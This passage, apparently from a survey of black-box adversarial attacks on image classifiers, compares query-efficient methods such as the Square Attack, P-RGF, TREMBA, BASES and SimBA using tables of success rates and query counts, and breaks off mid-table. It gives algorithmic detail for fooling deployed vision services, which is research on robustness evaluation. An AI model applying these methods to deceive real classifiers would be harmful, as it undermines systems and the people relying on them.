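The version in the first row uses no spatial regularity. On the same network, the bandit attack averaged 727 queries with a median of 136, even with tiles. Searching the corners was therefore enough to cut the mean almost in half, while the median stayed about the same. The rest of the Square Attack's reduction in queries came from the shapes and the initialization.

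### Queries at ε = 0.05

The next table gives the failure rate and the mean and median number of queries for untargeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries. It includes two evolutionary attacks, which generate many candidates, keep the best and vary them. One searches only the corners.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
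| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722, 237 | not reported | not reported |
| Evolutionary, continuous | 0.8%, 630, 259 | 0.0%, 270, 143 | 0.1%, 219, 107 |
| Evolutionary, corners | 2.3%, 424, 20 | 1.2%, 417, 20 | 0.5%, 211, 2 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Square | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

On ResNet-50 the Square Attack needed a tenth as many queries as the bandit attack and a little over half as many as SignHunter. It had the lowest mean query count on all three networks. Only the corner-based evolutionary attack had a lower median, and only on Inception-v3. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the bandit attack and SignHunter themselves, but copied the parsimonious and evolutionary results from the original papers, which used different images. The choice of images is unlikely to explain such large differences. The means again exclude failures, which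 if anything puts the Square Attack at a disadvantage.

In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a budget of 100,000 queries, the Square Attack succeeded on every image with a median of 2,859 queries. That is about a quarter of the NES median under the same perturbation limit. The parsimonious attack also succeeded on every image, with a median of 5,116 queries. More recently, Zheng and colleagues ranked an attack called MCG first among score-based methods in their benchmark, but MCG also uses surrogate models.

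### Spending the whole perturbation budget

These savings come with larger perturbations. NES moves each component by 0.01 per step, so it needs at least five steps to reach a limit of 0.05, and on an easy image it may succeed after two steps with a change of only 0.02. The sign-based attacks use the full ε from the first query, so even if the initial stripes fool the classifier, the perturbation is as large as one found after thousands of queries.

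On Inception-v3, a perturbation that changes every component by 0.05 has an ℓ2 norm more than 20 times that of ZOO's average untargeted perturbation. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that every attack they compared produces visible changes at ε = 0.05, so they also tested the Square Attack at ε = 4/255, or four brightness levels, where they consider the changes imperceptible. Each cell again gives the failure rate, mean and median.

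| Classifier | ε = 0.05 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 5.4%, 1,013, 391 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.3%, 652, 213 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0%, 31, 1 | 0.5%, 424, 115 |

Cutting the perturbation to less than a third multiplied the mean number of queries by 9 on ResNet-50 and by 14 on VGG-16. The factor of 5 on Inception-v3 understates the added difficulty, because the attack failed on many more images there. Even with the smaller perturbation, the Square Attack's mean of 652 queries on ResNet-50 is lower than the bandit attack's 727 at ε = 0.05, so its advantage doesn't come only from the larger limit.

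Moon and colleagues compared the parsimonious attack with the bandit attack at decreasing perturbation limits ε. The last two columns cover only the images on which NES succeeded at the same ε.

| ε | Success, parsimonious | Success, bandits | Mean queries, parsimonious | Mean queries, bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.5% | 94.9% | 376 | 603 |
| 0.03 | 95.9% | 91.3% | 537 | 774 |
| 0.01 | 81.3% | 72.4% | 852 | 1,052 |

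As ε falls, the parsimonious attack's lead in success rate grows from 3.6 to 8.9 percentage points, but its saving in queries shrinks from 38% to 19%. Coarse blocks probably suffice less often when each component can move only slightly, so the attack has to continue to finer blocks.

### Classifiers that hide their gradients

Some defences make a classifier's gradient useless, for example by making it almost zero or erratic from one point to the next, without removing the adversarial examples nearby. This gradient masking can make a classifier look robust when researchers test it only with gradient-based attacks. Attacks that estimate gradients from scores can fail in the same way. The Square Attack compares images that differ by up to 2ε, so it can step over a small region where the slope is misleading.

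Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on three MNIST classifiers with known masking. One was trained with logit pairing, which encourages similar logits, and another with logit squeezing, which encourages small ones. The third was trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, but only for ℓ∞ perturbations. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

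| Classifier and limit | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |

On the first two classifiers, white-box PGD needed 10,000 restarts to match a single run of the Square Attack. SignHunter did poorly on all three, so giving up gradient estimation doesn't by itself make an attack effective. In the ℓ2 test, SignHunter could search only perturbations that change every component by the same magnitude.

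Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, made the Square Attack part of AutoAttack, a standard test for defences. AutoAttack combines it with three white-box attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a rescaled margin loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The Square Attack gets one run of 5,000 queries, and an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The settings are fixed in advance, so researchers can't weaken the test by tuning it badly.

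On 48 of 49 deterministic classifiers, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and on 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. The Square Attack did best against a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and so makes the classifier's output discontinuous. The defence's paper had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The better PGD version reduced robust accuracy to 32.3% and the Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%, while FAB did not fool the classifier on any image. With ten restarts of 10,000 queries, the Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 8.0% in a test on 500 images.

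The Square Attack was also usually the strongest of the four on MNIST classifiers. It did worse on most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. On a well-known one, it left 53.1% of images correctly classified, while AutoAttack as a whole left 44.0%. On another defence the figures were 71.4% and 0.3%, so an attacker with access to a classifier's gradients may still fool it very easily even if it withstands the Square Attack. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. Researchers still use it that way. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and reports results from all four attacks combined.

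## Directions borrowed from surrogate models, 2019 to 2026

The Square Attack places its squares by the same rule on every image. An attacker who has a surrogate model can compute its gradient at the image without querying the target, and use that gradient to guess where the target is weak. Starting in 2019, researchers combined these guesses with queries, using the target's scores to correct them.

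### Why an unreliable gradient still helps

A transfer attack follows the surrogate's gradient for many steps without feedback from the target. If the two models respond differently to the image, the attack can end at a point that only the surrogate misclassifies. An attacker with access to the target's scores can measure the slope of the target's loss along the surrogate's gradient, and reverse or abandon that direction when it doesn't help.

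Let α be the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. A gradient estimated from m random directions in d dimensions has a cosine of about √(m/d) with the true gradient, so the surrogate's gradient is as accurate as an estimate from about α²d random directions. When α = 0.05, the two gradients are 87 degrees apart, and a step along the surrogate's gradient changes the loss only 5% as much as the same step along the target's. That still matches an estimate from about 670 random directions for an Inception-v3 input, which has 268,203 dimensions, but only about eight for CIFAR-10 and two for MNIST.

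In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya and colleagues measured the cosine between local and target gradients on MNIST and CIFAR-10, found it close to zero, and concluded that simply combining the gradients was not feasible. They cited a similar result for ImageNet. However, a cosine close to zero can be valuable in 268,203 dimensions even if it would be useless in 784.

Adversarial examples that fail to transfer can still be useful as starting points. In a targeted ImageNet experiment, starting the NES attack from these failed examples instead of the original photographs reduced the number of queries per success from 19,030 to 14,939. The same change reduced AutoZOOM's number from 45,166 to 31,174.

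### Biasing the random directions

Cheng and colleagues used the surrogate's gradient inside a gradient estimator, which they called P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free). Let v be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1. The attack samples directions of the form

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w,

where w is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to v. It then multiplies each direction by the slope measured along it and averages the results, as NES does. With λ = 1 it uses the surrogate alone, and with λ = 0 it avoids the surrogate's direction altogether.

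The best λ depends on α, on the number of dimensions d and on the number of sampled directions q. Cheng and colleagues derived it by minimising the expected squared distance between the true gradient and a rescaled estimate:

| Squared cosine α² | Best λ |
|---|---|
| At most 1/(d + 2q − 2) | 0 |
| Between the two limits | (1 − α²)(α²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²dq − α⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1) |
| At least (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2) | 1 |

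The attack uses 50 directions per estimate. On Inception-v3, this puts the lower limit at a cosine of 0.0019 between v and the true gradient, and the upper limit at 0.019. At a cosine of 0.01, the formula gives λ = 0.013, and the resulting estimate has a cosine of about 0.0146 with the true gradient, barely more than the 0.0137 from unbiased sampling. Above 0.019, the attack uses v as its estimate and skips the 50 queries. Much of the saving in queries probably comes from these steps.

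The attacker doesn't know α and has to estimate it. One finite difference gives the slope along v, which equals α times the gradient's length. To find that length, the attacker measures the slopes along ten random directions. Their squares average the squared length divided by d, so

gradient length ≈ √(d × average squared slope).

With ten directions, the typical error is about 22%, which is tolerable because the result is used only to set λ. Cheng and colleagues repeated this measurement every ten steps.

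They tested P-RGF in the untargeted ℓ2 comparison described earlier, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The table gives the mean number of queries per successful attack, next to the earlier figures for random directions. Every success rate was at least 96.5%.

| Sampling | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| Biased, λ fixed at 0.5 | 1,119 | 710 | 635 |
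| Biased, λ fixed at 0.05 | 1,021 | 624 | 511 |
| Biased, λ adapted | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Random, with tiles | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| Biased, λ adapted, with tiles | 649 | 250 | 232 |

Adapting λ cut the mean number of queries by 43 to 61%, far more than either fixed value did. On Inception-v3, Cheng and colleagues found that the surrogate's gradient matched the target's most closely at the start of an attack, so no fixed λ can suit the whole attack. The surrogate reduced queries by only 29 to 46% when the attack already used tiles, so the two kinds of prior knowledge partly overlap.

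### Searching only where a surrogate points

P-RGF can still move in any direction, but *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) restricts the search to surrogates' gradients. It keeps the bandit attack's running estimate of the gradient but replaces the random direction u with the gradient of a surrogate picked at random in each round. The attacker calculates this gradient at the current image and uses two queries to decide how much of it to add to the estimate.

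A few surrogate gradients may miss most of the target's gradient, in which case the search gets stuck. To avoid this, Yan and colleagues applied dropout, which switches off a random part of the surrogate's units. Each choice of units gives a somewhat different gradient, so one surrogate can supply many directions. The attack starts by dropping 5% of the units and raises that share by one percentage point per round, up to 50%.

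On Inception-v3, with ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm and a limit of 10,000 queries, the Subspace Attack averaged 462 queries and failed on 1.1% of images, while the bandit attack with tiles averaged 887 and failed on 4.2%. The surrogates clearly improved the bandit attack. But the Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, later averaged 197 queries and failed on 0.3% of images on the same network, with the same ε and query limit. Although the two tests used different images, a gap this large suggests that the choice of search method can matter more than a surrogate.

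Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, had a neural network learn the space to search. Their attack, TREMBA, has two parts. An encoder E compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder D turns z into a perturbation:

δ = ε · tanh(D(z)).

Huang and Zhang trained an encoder E and a decoder so that the perturbation decoded from z = E(x) fools a set of surrogates. A tanh function keeps every component of the perturbation between −ε and ε. To attack a new target, TREMBA starts from the z for the input image and adjusts it with NES, so it searches over 1,568 numbers instead of about 150,000 image components.

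The attacks aimed to make classifiers label ImageNet photographs as a tench, a kind of fish, with ε = 0.031 and a limit of 50,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate and an adjusted mean number of queries. The adjustment raises every attack to the best success rate in its column by counting each missing success as 50,000 queries, so failing on hard images does not lower an attack's mean.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
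|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 94.9%, 12,283 | 93.9%, 14,418 | 95.7%, 12,538 | 97.8%, 10,276 |
| NES from a surrogate's example | 96.3%, 6,854 | 96.0%, 8,737 | 96.6%, 8,627 | 98.0%, 9,375 |
| P-RGF | 96.1%, 6,951 | 90.3%, 10,221 | 91.8%, 11,563 | 88.9%, 14,596 |
| AutoZOOM | 25.8%, 40,195 | 26.3%, 39,681 | 32.0%, 37,628 | 27.0%, 39,689 |
| TREMBA | 98.5%, 853 | 96.4%, 1,206 | 98.5%, 1,124 | 99.2%, 1,210 |

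TREMBA needed roughly a tenth as many queries as NES. Both TREMBA and AutoZOOM search a compressed space, but AutoZOOM did worst, so the smaller search space can't be the main reason. Unlike AutoZOOM's autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce photographs, TREMBA's is trained to fool classifiers. TREMBA's perturbations contain visible features of the target class, such as fish scales, and Huang and Zhang argue that these features carry over between networks better than noise does.

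The table also weakens the case for P-RGF, which Cheng and colleagues had tested only in untargeted attacks. In the table, P-RGF saved many queries on VGG-19 but did worse than NES on MobileNet-v2. On one MNIST network it succeeded on 68.5% of images, against 97.9% for NES. A surrogate's gradient helps little when images have as few dimensions as MNIST's, but that alone doesn't explain why it made the attack worse.

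### Searching over the weights of an ensemble

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, reduced the search to 20 numbers. Their attack, BASES, gives each of 20 surrogates a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For any set of weights, a white-box attack on the surrogates produces a perturbation by minimising

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₂₀L₂₀,

where L_i is the loss on surrogate i. Different weights give different perturbations, and the attacker uses the target's scores to choose among them:

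1. Start with equal weights, produce the perturbed image and query the target.
2. If the attack fails, pick one surrogate. Produce one image with its weight raised and another with its weight lowered.
3. Query the target with both images and keep the weights that gave the lower loss.
4. Repeat with the next surrogate until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

If the target resembles the third surrogate, for example, raising w₃ should lower the target's loss, and the next perturbations will be optimized mainly to fool that surrogate. Cai and colleagues got about the same results when they adjusted the weights with the target's true gradient, so using queries instead loses little.

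The attacks were targeted and ran on 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ limit of 16 brightness levels. BASES could use at most 50 queries per image, while the other attacks, including GFCS, could use up to 500. GFCS tries surrogate gradients one after another. Each table cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries.

| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 89.2%, 92 | 90.5%, 70 | 85.1%, 100 |
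| GFCS | 89.1%, 101 | 95.2%, 76 | 92.9%, 86 |
| BASES | 95.9%, 3.0 | 99.4%, 1.8 | 99.7%, 1.8 |

Much of this success comes from transfer alone. On VGG-19, the first query, with equal weights, succeeded on 54% of images, and the search raised that to 96% within 50 queries. The perturbation limit is also twice the one Huang and Zhang used for the tench attacks, which partly explains why TREMBA needs so few queries here. In untargeted attacks, BASES averaged 1.2 queries, so at least about four in five successes took a single query.

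The size of the ensemble matters. With ten surrogates BASES still reached 98% on DenseNet-121, but with four it struggled on all three targets.

BASES also changed the top label on Google Cloud Vision for 91% of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries and a perturbation limit of 12 brightness levels. Huang and Zhang had reported 8 queries for TREMBA on the same service, but from only ten images. Both tests were untargeted, so replacing the top label with a near-synonym counted as a success.

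### Better starting points

An attacker can also use a surrogate only to choose where the search begins, and then run any score-based attack. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya and colleagues first attacked an ensemble of local models and submitted the resulting image to the target model. If the image failed to fool the target model, they started NES or AutoZOOM from it, still measuring the perturbation from the original image. Their attacks on ordinary classifiers were targeted at the least likely class. The table gives the total number of queries, including those from failed attacks, divided by the number of successes.

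| Target | Direct transfers | NES, original start | NES, local start | AutoZOOM, original start | AutoZOOM, local start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.8% | 3,284 | 1,000 | 1,610 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 1,091 | 340 | 1,203 | 276 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 | 44,354 | 30,089 |

Query counts fell most where transfer was easy, since each direct transfer takes one query. The starting points also helped on images that did not transfer. For those in CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM's query count fell from 2,143 to 781.

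Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, train a network to propose starting points, and improve it from one attacked image to the next. Their generator, MCG, turns an image and a list of random numbers into a perturbation. They treat each image as a separate task and look for generator settings that adapt quickly to a new one. In training, they copy the shared settings φ for each of 16 images, improve each copy with four steps against a surrogate, and then move φ towards the average of the copies:

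φ_new = φ + β · average of (φ_i − φ).

Training gives φ a setting that a few more steps should make good for most images, though it isn't the best for any one of them. When an attack begins, Yin and colleagues retrain the surrogate's last three layers on the target's recorded outputs for earlier images, so that the surrogate matches the target more closely. They then use the updated surrogate to adapt the generator to the new image, and pass the resulting perturbation to another attack.

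On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, MCG cut the Square Attack's mean query count from 227 to 40 on one target model and from 342 to 58 on another. The median fell to 1 on all four target models, so the generator's first proposal fooled each model on at least half of the images. A good first guess is much harder to make in targeted attacks, where only one class counts as success. In targeted attacks on two of these models, MCG cut the mean for NES by only 24% and 16%, compared with 56% and 69% in untargeted attacks.

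*PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) uses surrogates in two further ways. TGEA, an evolutionary attack, evolves a population of candidates on the surrogate and then continues on the target. SGSA guides the Square Attack with saliency maps at several scales, which mark the parts of the image that most affect the surrogate's loss. Ntais and Avgerinos report that on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both need 30 to 60% fewer queries than attacks without a surrogate. SGSA uses the fewest queries, and TGEA succeeds most often. P-RGF achieves a similar saving on a different kind of attack.

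### Retraining the surrogate on the target's answers

Each query gives the attacker an image and the target's output for it, which could serve as training data for the local models without further queries. Suya and colleagues tested this by retraining their local models on the images generated during each attack. On MNIST, retraining after NES attacks raised the local models' transfer rate from 60.6% to 77.9%. Combining retraining with local starting points reduced the number of queries NES needed per success from 1,000 to 671.

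On CIFAR-10, the same procedure lowered the transfer rate from 65.6% to 33.4% and raised the number of queries the combined attack needed from 340 to 427. Suya and colleagues suspect that the images along one attack's path are too similar for a model to learn much from them. They did not try the procedure on ImageNet because retraining there took too much computation.

They suggest mixing ordinary images into the training set as one remedy. MCG does this and also leaves most of the surrogate fixed, which may be why it avoids the problem. Cai and colleagues, however, describe the gains from such retraining as very slight.

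### Letting the attacker choose the images

All these averages are for an attacker who must attack every image in a fixed set. Some attackers need only a few successes, on any images, and could save many queries because images vary so much in difficulty. Among the ImageNet images that did not transfer, NES needed 1,522 queries on average for the easiest tenth, compared with nearly 15,000 for the whole set.

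To recognise easy images in advance, Suya and colleagues first rank images by how many local models they can fool with each one and how few white-box steps this takes. They submit one candidate per image to the target in that order. If they need more successes, they rank the remaining images by the target's loss on those candidates and run the full attack on the most promising ones.

In one test, the attacker wanted ten successful attacks from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against an adversarially trained classifier. This strategy took an average of 20.4 queries in total, compared with 24,054 for attacking images to the end in random order.

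Most of that thousandfold difference comes from trying a single transfer on each image before starting long attacks. When Suya and colleagues submitted the transfer candidates in random order, ten successes took about 101 queries, so ranking the candidates cut the number of queries by a factor of five. The advantage also shrinks once the easy images run out. In targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, the first success took 28 queries instead of 15,046, but ten successes took 78,844 instead of 285,855.

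### When surrogate and target differ

Many of these experiments use surrogates that closely resemble the target. BASES attacked VGG-19 with VGG-13 and VGG-16 in its ensemble, DenseNet-121 with two other DenseNets, and ResNeXt-50 with ResNeXt-101. P-RGF used ResNet-152 as its surrogate and saved the largest share of queries on ResNet-50.

Surrogates can still help when their architecture differs from the target's, though they help less. Yan and colleagues used old AlexNet and VGG networks as surrogates to attack a CIFAR-10 network designed by automatic search. Their attack needed 250 queries on average, compared with 373 for the bandit attack. Cai and colleagues tested a harder case by preparing a list of perturbations with VGG-19 as a stand-in target and replaying them on six other classifiers. The perturbations fooled five of the classifiers almost every time. The sixth was a large vision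 transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and differs in design from nearly all the surrogates. The first perturbation fooled it on 18% of images, and trying the whole list raised this to 63%.

Training data can matter even more. Yan and colleagues trained surrogates on three sets of images and used them to attack the same CIFAR-10 target. Each cell gives the mean number of queries and the failure rate.

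| Surrogates' training images | Without dropout | With dropout up to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000, the target's own training set | 59, 1.4% | 111, 0.2% |
| 10,000 others | 239, 3.2% | 212, 0.3% |
| 2,000 others | 519, 9.6% | 392, 0.3% |

Without dropout, training the surrogates on the target's training set instead of 2,000 separate images cut the mean number of queries almost ninefold. The bandit attack without surrogates averaged 713 queries and failed on 1.2% of images. Even the weakest surrogates reduced the number of queries, but they lowered the failure rate only with dropout. Dropout helps when the surrogates are poor, although it slows the attack when they are good.

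Adversarial training creates the sharpest mismatch between surrogate and target. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya and colleagues used ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models as both surrogates and targets. Each table cell gives the share of adversarial examples that transferred directly and the reduction in AutoZOOM's queries.

| Target | Ordinary surrogates | Adversarially trained surrogates |
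|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6%, 77.1% | 18.4%, 35.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 10.1%, 3.8% | 40.7%, 20.5% |

An ordinary surrogate was almost useless against an adversarially trained target. Suya and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of model rely on different features, so perturbing the noisy details that ordinary models use has little effect on adversarially trained ones. Adversarial examples made with an ensemble of all five models, which included both kinds, transferred to the adversarially trained target only 9.5% of the time, probably because the white-box attack concentrated on the models that were easiest to fool. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained could try an ensemble of each kind on the first few images and continue with the better one.

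The advantage returns when the surrogate matches the target. Huang and Zhang attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier using another such classifier as the surrogate. TREMBA succeeded on 49.6% of images and NES on 29.7%, and TREMBA's adjusted mean was less than a quarter of NES's.

Surrogates helped to varying degrees against other defences. Yan and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples from several other networks, and ordinary surrogates still reduced the mean number of queries from 931 to 607. Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF, with a smoothed surrogate gradient, on classifiers that transform their input. Against random transformations, its success rate was 60.4%, compared with 19.5% for an attack that used random directions without a surrogate. Random transformations make small score differences unreliable, which probably hurts the attack without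 a surrogate more. Against a denoising network, the two rates were nearly equal, at 51.4% and 50.3%.

### What the query count leaves out

The low query counts of these attacks do not include the work done on surrogates. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, notes that P-RGF assumes full access to a surrogate. The other attacks need at least as much:

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides queries |
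|---|---|
| P-RGF | One trained ImageNet classifier |
| Subspace Attack | Three surrogates trained on 75,000 separate images, for ImageNet |
| TREMBA | Four classifiers, 49,000 images and a separate generator for each target class |
| BASES | Twenty varied classifiers and about 18 seconds of computing per query |
| MCG | A surrogate and, for CIFAR-10, the full training set of 50,000 images |

Comparing attacks by query count alone therefore ignores differences in what the attackers know. The Square Attack's 197 queries on Inception-v3 aren't directly comparable to BASES's one or two on other ImageNet networks. BASES also replaces many queries with computation. Three queries take about 54 seconds on the graphics card that Cai and colleagues used, and 50 take 15 minutes.

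This objection is weaker for ordinary photographs. Cai and colleagues took all their surrogates from Torchvision, a free software library that then offered 56 classifiers trained on ImageNet. An attacker can download these once and use them against any number of targets. A TREMBA or MCG generator also needs to be trained only once. P-RGF saved 564 queries per image on Inception-v3, or about $1.35 per image at the Clarifai price quoted earlier. If queries are expensive or arouse suspicion, saving them is worth the work of obtaining surrogates and training generators.

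The reply is weaker for tasks with few public models, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker would have to collect labelled data or query the target for labels. Suppose surrogates trained on 2,000 images labelled by the target were as good as those Yan and colleagues trained on 2,000 images. The Subspace Attack saved 321 queries per image with those surrogates, so the attacker would have to attack seven images to save more queries than the labelling used. For a single image, the labelling would use about six times as many queries as it saved. This estimate may be optimistic, because Suya and colleagues say that training a substitute through queries has had limited success on complex targets.

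## Smaller and sparser perturbations, 2017 to 2026

Most of the attacks described so far treat the perturbation budget as fixed and try to use fewer queries within it. *Back in Black* names smaller perturbations as the other main aim of research on score-based attacks. An attacker who wants a small perturbation keeps querying after the first success, so the total number of queries depends on when the attacker stops.

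### Succeed first, then shrink

ZOO and AutoZOOM balance the perturbation's length against a loss that drops to zero once the classifier gives the wanted label. From then on the attack only shrinks the perturbation, until the label is about to change back.

The second stage can use most of the queries. In *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran ZOO on 100 ImageNet images and found that its untargeted attacks first succeeded after 15,631 queries on average. ZOO's original experiments ran the same kind of attack for 384,000 queries, so about 96% of those queries probably went into shrinking the perturbation.

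These counts also give a fairer comparison with NES, which stops at its first success. In the same tests, NES took 4,785 queries for an untargeted attack and 34,128 for a targeted one, while ZOO took 15,631 and 2.11 million. ZOO therefore needed about 3 times as many queries as NES in untargeted attacks and 62 times as many in targeted ones. Both ratios are below the factor of 100 to 1,000 that Ilyas and colleagues had claimed.

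AutoZOOM shortened the first stage. Its targeted attacks on ImageNet first succeeded after about 14,000 queries, with a perturbation of ℓ2 length of about 6, and then used more random directions per step to shrink it. Zhao and colleagues instead separated the two aims with a standard optimisation technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Their attack, ZO-ADMM, keeps two copies of the perturbation, δ and z, and solves

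minimise f(x + δ) + γ‖z‖₂², subject to z = δ,

where f is a targeted loss like ZOO's and γ sets the weight on length. A third list of numbers, u, records how far the two copies disagree, and a constant ρ sets how strongly the attack pulls them together. Each round has three steps:

1. Shrink z. The best value for each component is ρ/(ρ + 2γ) times the corresponding component of δ − u/ρ, clipped to the allowed range.
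2. Estimate the gradient of f from 20 random directions, and move δ against it while keeping δ close to z.
3. Add ρ(z − δ) to u.

Shrinking the perturbation needs no queries, because the attacker knows its length without using the classifier. Only the gradient estimate needs queries, 21 per round. With the MNIST settings, γ = 1 and ρ = 10, the factor in the first step is 10/12, or about 0.83.

The table gives results for 1,800 targeted attacks on each set of small images. Each cell shows the success rate, the mean number of queries to the first success and the ℓ2 length of the perturbation.

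| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, white-box | 100%, none, 1.96 | 100%, none, 0.33 |
| ZOO | 98.8%, 12,161, 1.98 | 97.6%, 9,982, 0.36 |
| ZO-ADMM | 98.3%, 494, 1.98 | 98.7%, 421, 0.42 |
| ADMM with Bayesian optimisation | 87.0%, 52, 7.70 | 84.1%, 46, 5.29 |

ZO-ADMM reached its first success with about 4% of ZOO's queries. But the perturbation lengths in the table were probably measured later, at the end of the attack. Zhao and colleagues show that the length rises until the first success and then falls, and the lengths they report are close to those of the white-box attack. An attacker who stopped after 494 queries would therefore probably have a perturbation longer than 1.98.

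Bayesian optimisation, shown in the last row, fits a statistical model to the scores received so far and chooses the next query where the model predicts the largest improvement. It succeeded with about a tenth as many queries as ZO-ADMM, but its perturbations were 4 times as long on MNIST and 13 times as long on CIFAR-10.

*A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) found a similar conflict among methods that estimate gradients. In a comparison on Inception-v3 that used only five images, ZO-PSGD usually succeeded first, while ZO-AdaMM needed the smallest distortion.

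### SimBA, one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed an attack that limits the length through its choice of steps and needs no length term in the loss. The attacker chooses a step size s and a set of directions that each have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. The attack, SimBA, then works as follows:

1. Pick at random a direction q that the attack has not yet tried.
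2. Query the image with s·q added. Keep the change if the true class's probability falls.
3. Otherwise, query the image with s·q subtracted, and keep that change if the probability falls.
4. If neither helps, leave the image as it is. Repeat until the label changes.

Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.70. Adding the first direction raises the probability to 0.71, and subtracting that direction lowers it to 0.68, so the attacker uses two queries and keeps the subtraction. Adding the next direction lowers the probability to 0.66, so the attacker keeps that change after one query. If one sign always helps and each is equally likely to be the one that does, a step takes 1.5 queries on average, and Guo and colleagues measured 1.4 to 1.5.

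Untargeted SimBA uses only the true class's probability, which remains the highest until the attack succeeds. It could therefore run against a service that returns only the top label and its probability. Targeted SimBA raises the target class's probability instead, so it needs that score from the start.

Guo and colleagues tested two sets of directions, both with s = 0.2. In the pixel basis, each direction is one colour channel of one pixel, and a step changes it by 51 brightness levels. The low-frequency version, SimBA-DCT, uses the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. It starts with the slowest-varying eighth of these patterns and adds faster-varying ones if those run out.

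A wave pattern spreads each step over the whole image. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, one step changes no pixel by more than 0.2 × 2/224, or about 0.0018, which is just under half a brightness level in an 8-bit file. Rounding to 8 bits would erase a single step, but many steps together would survive.

On a sample ImageNet image, 98% of the low-frequency directions lowered the true class's probability when either added to or subtracted from the image, compared with 73% of the single-pixel directions. The low-frequency steps also tended to lower it more. This fits the earlier finding that gradients of image classifiers vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels.

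### How long the perturbation can get

The length of a SimBA perturbation follows from Pythagoras's theorem. After T accepted steps the perturbation is

δ = ±s·q₁ ± s·q₂ … ± s·q_T.

The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so the squared length of the sum is the sum of the squared lengths:

‖δ‖₂² = s² + s² + … + s² = T·s², and therefore ‖δ‖₂ = s√T.

Rejected directions add no length, and clipping pixels to the valid range can only shorten the perturbation, so its length is at most s√T. With s = 0.2, this limit is 2 after 100 accepted steps and 5 after 625.

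The formula also shows how SimBA trades queries for length. Suppose the loss is nearly linear, so that each accepted step lowers the true class's score by c·s on average. To lower it by a total of P, the attack needs T·c·s = P. Substituting s = P/(c·T) into s√T gives a length of

P/(c√T).

Halving the perturbation's length therefore takes four times as many steps, each a quarter of the size. This holds only while the attack has unused directions about as good as the earlier ones.

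Guo and colleagues compared SimBA with earlier attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The classifier was ResNet-50 for every attack except AutoZOOM, whose published result is for Inception-v3. Each cell gives the success rate, the mean number of queries and the mean ℓ2 length of the perturbation.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 85.4%, 28,174, 8.27 | 98.7%, 20,614, 11.39 |
| Bandits with tiles | 80.5%, 5,251, 5.00 | not reported |
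| AutoZOOM | not reported | 100%, 13,525, 26.74 |
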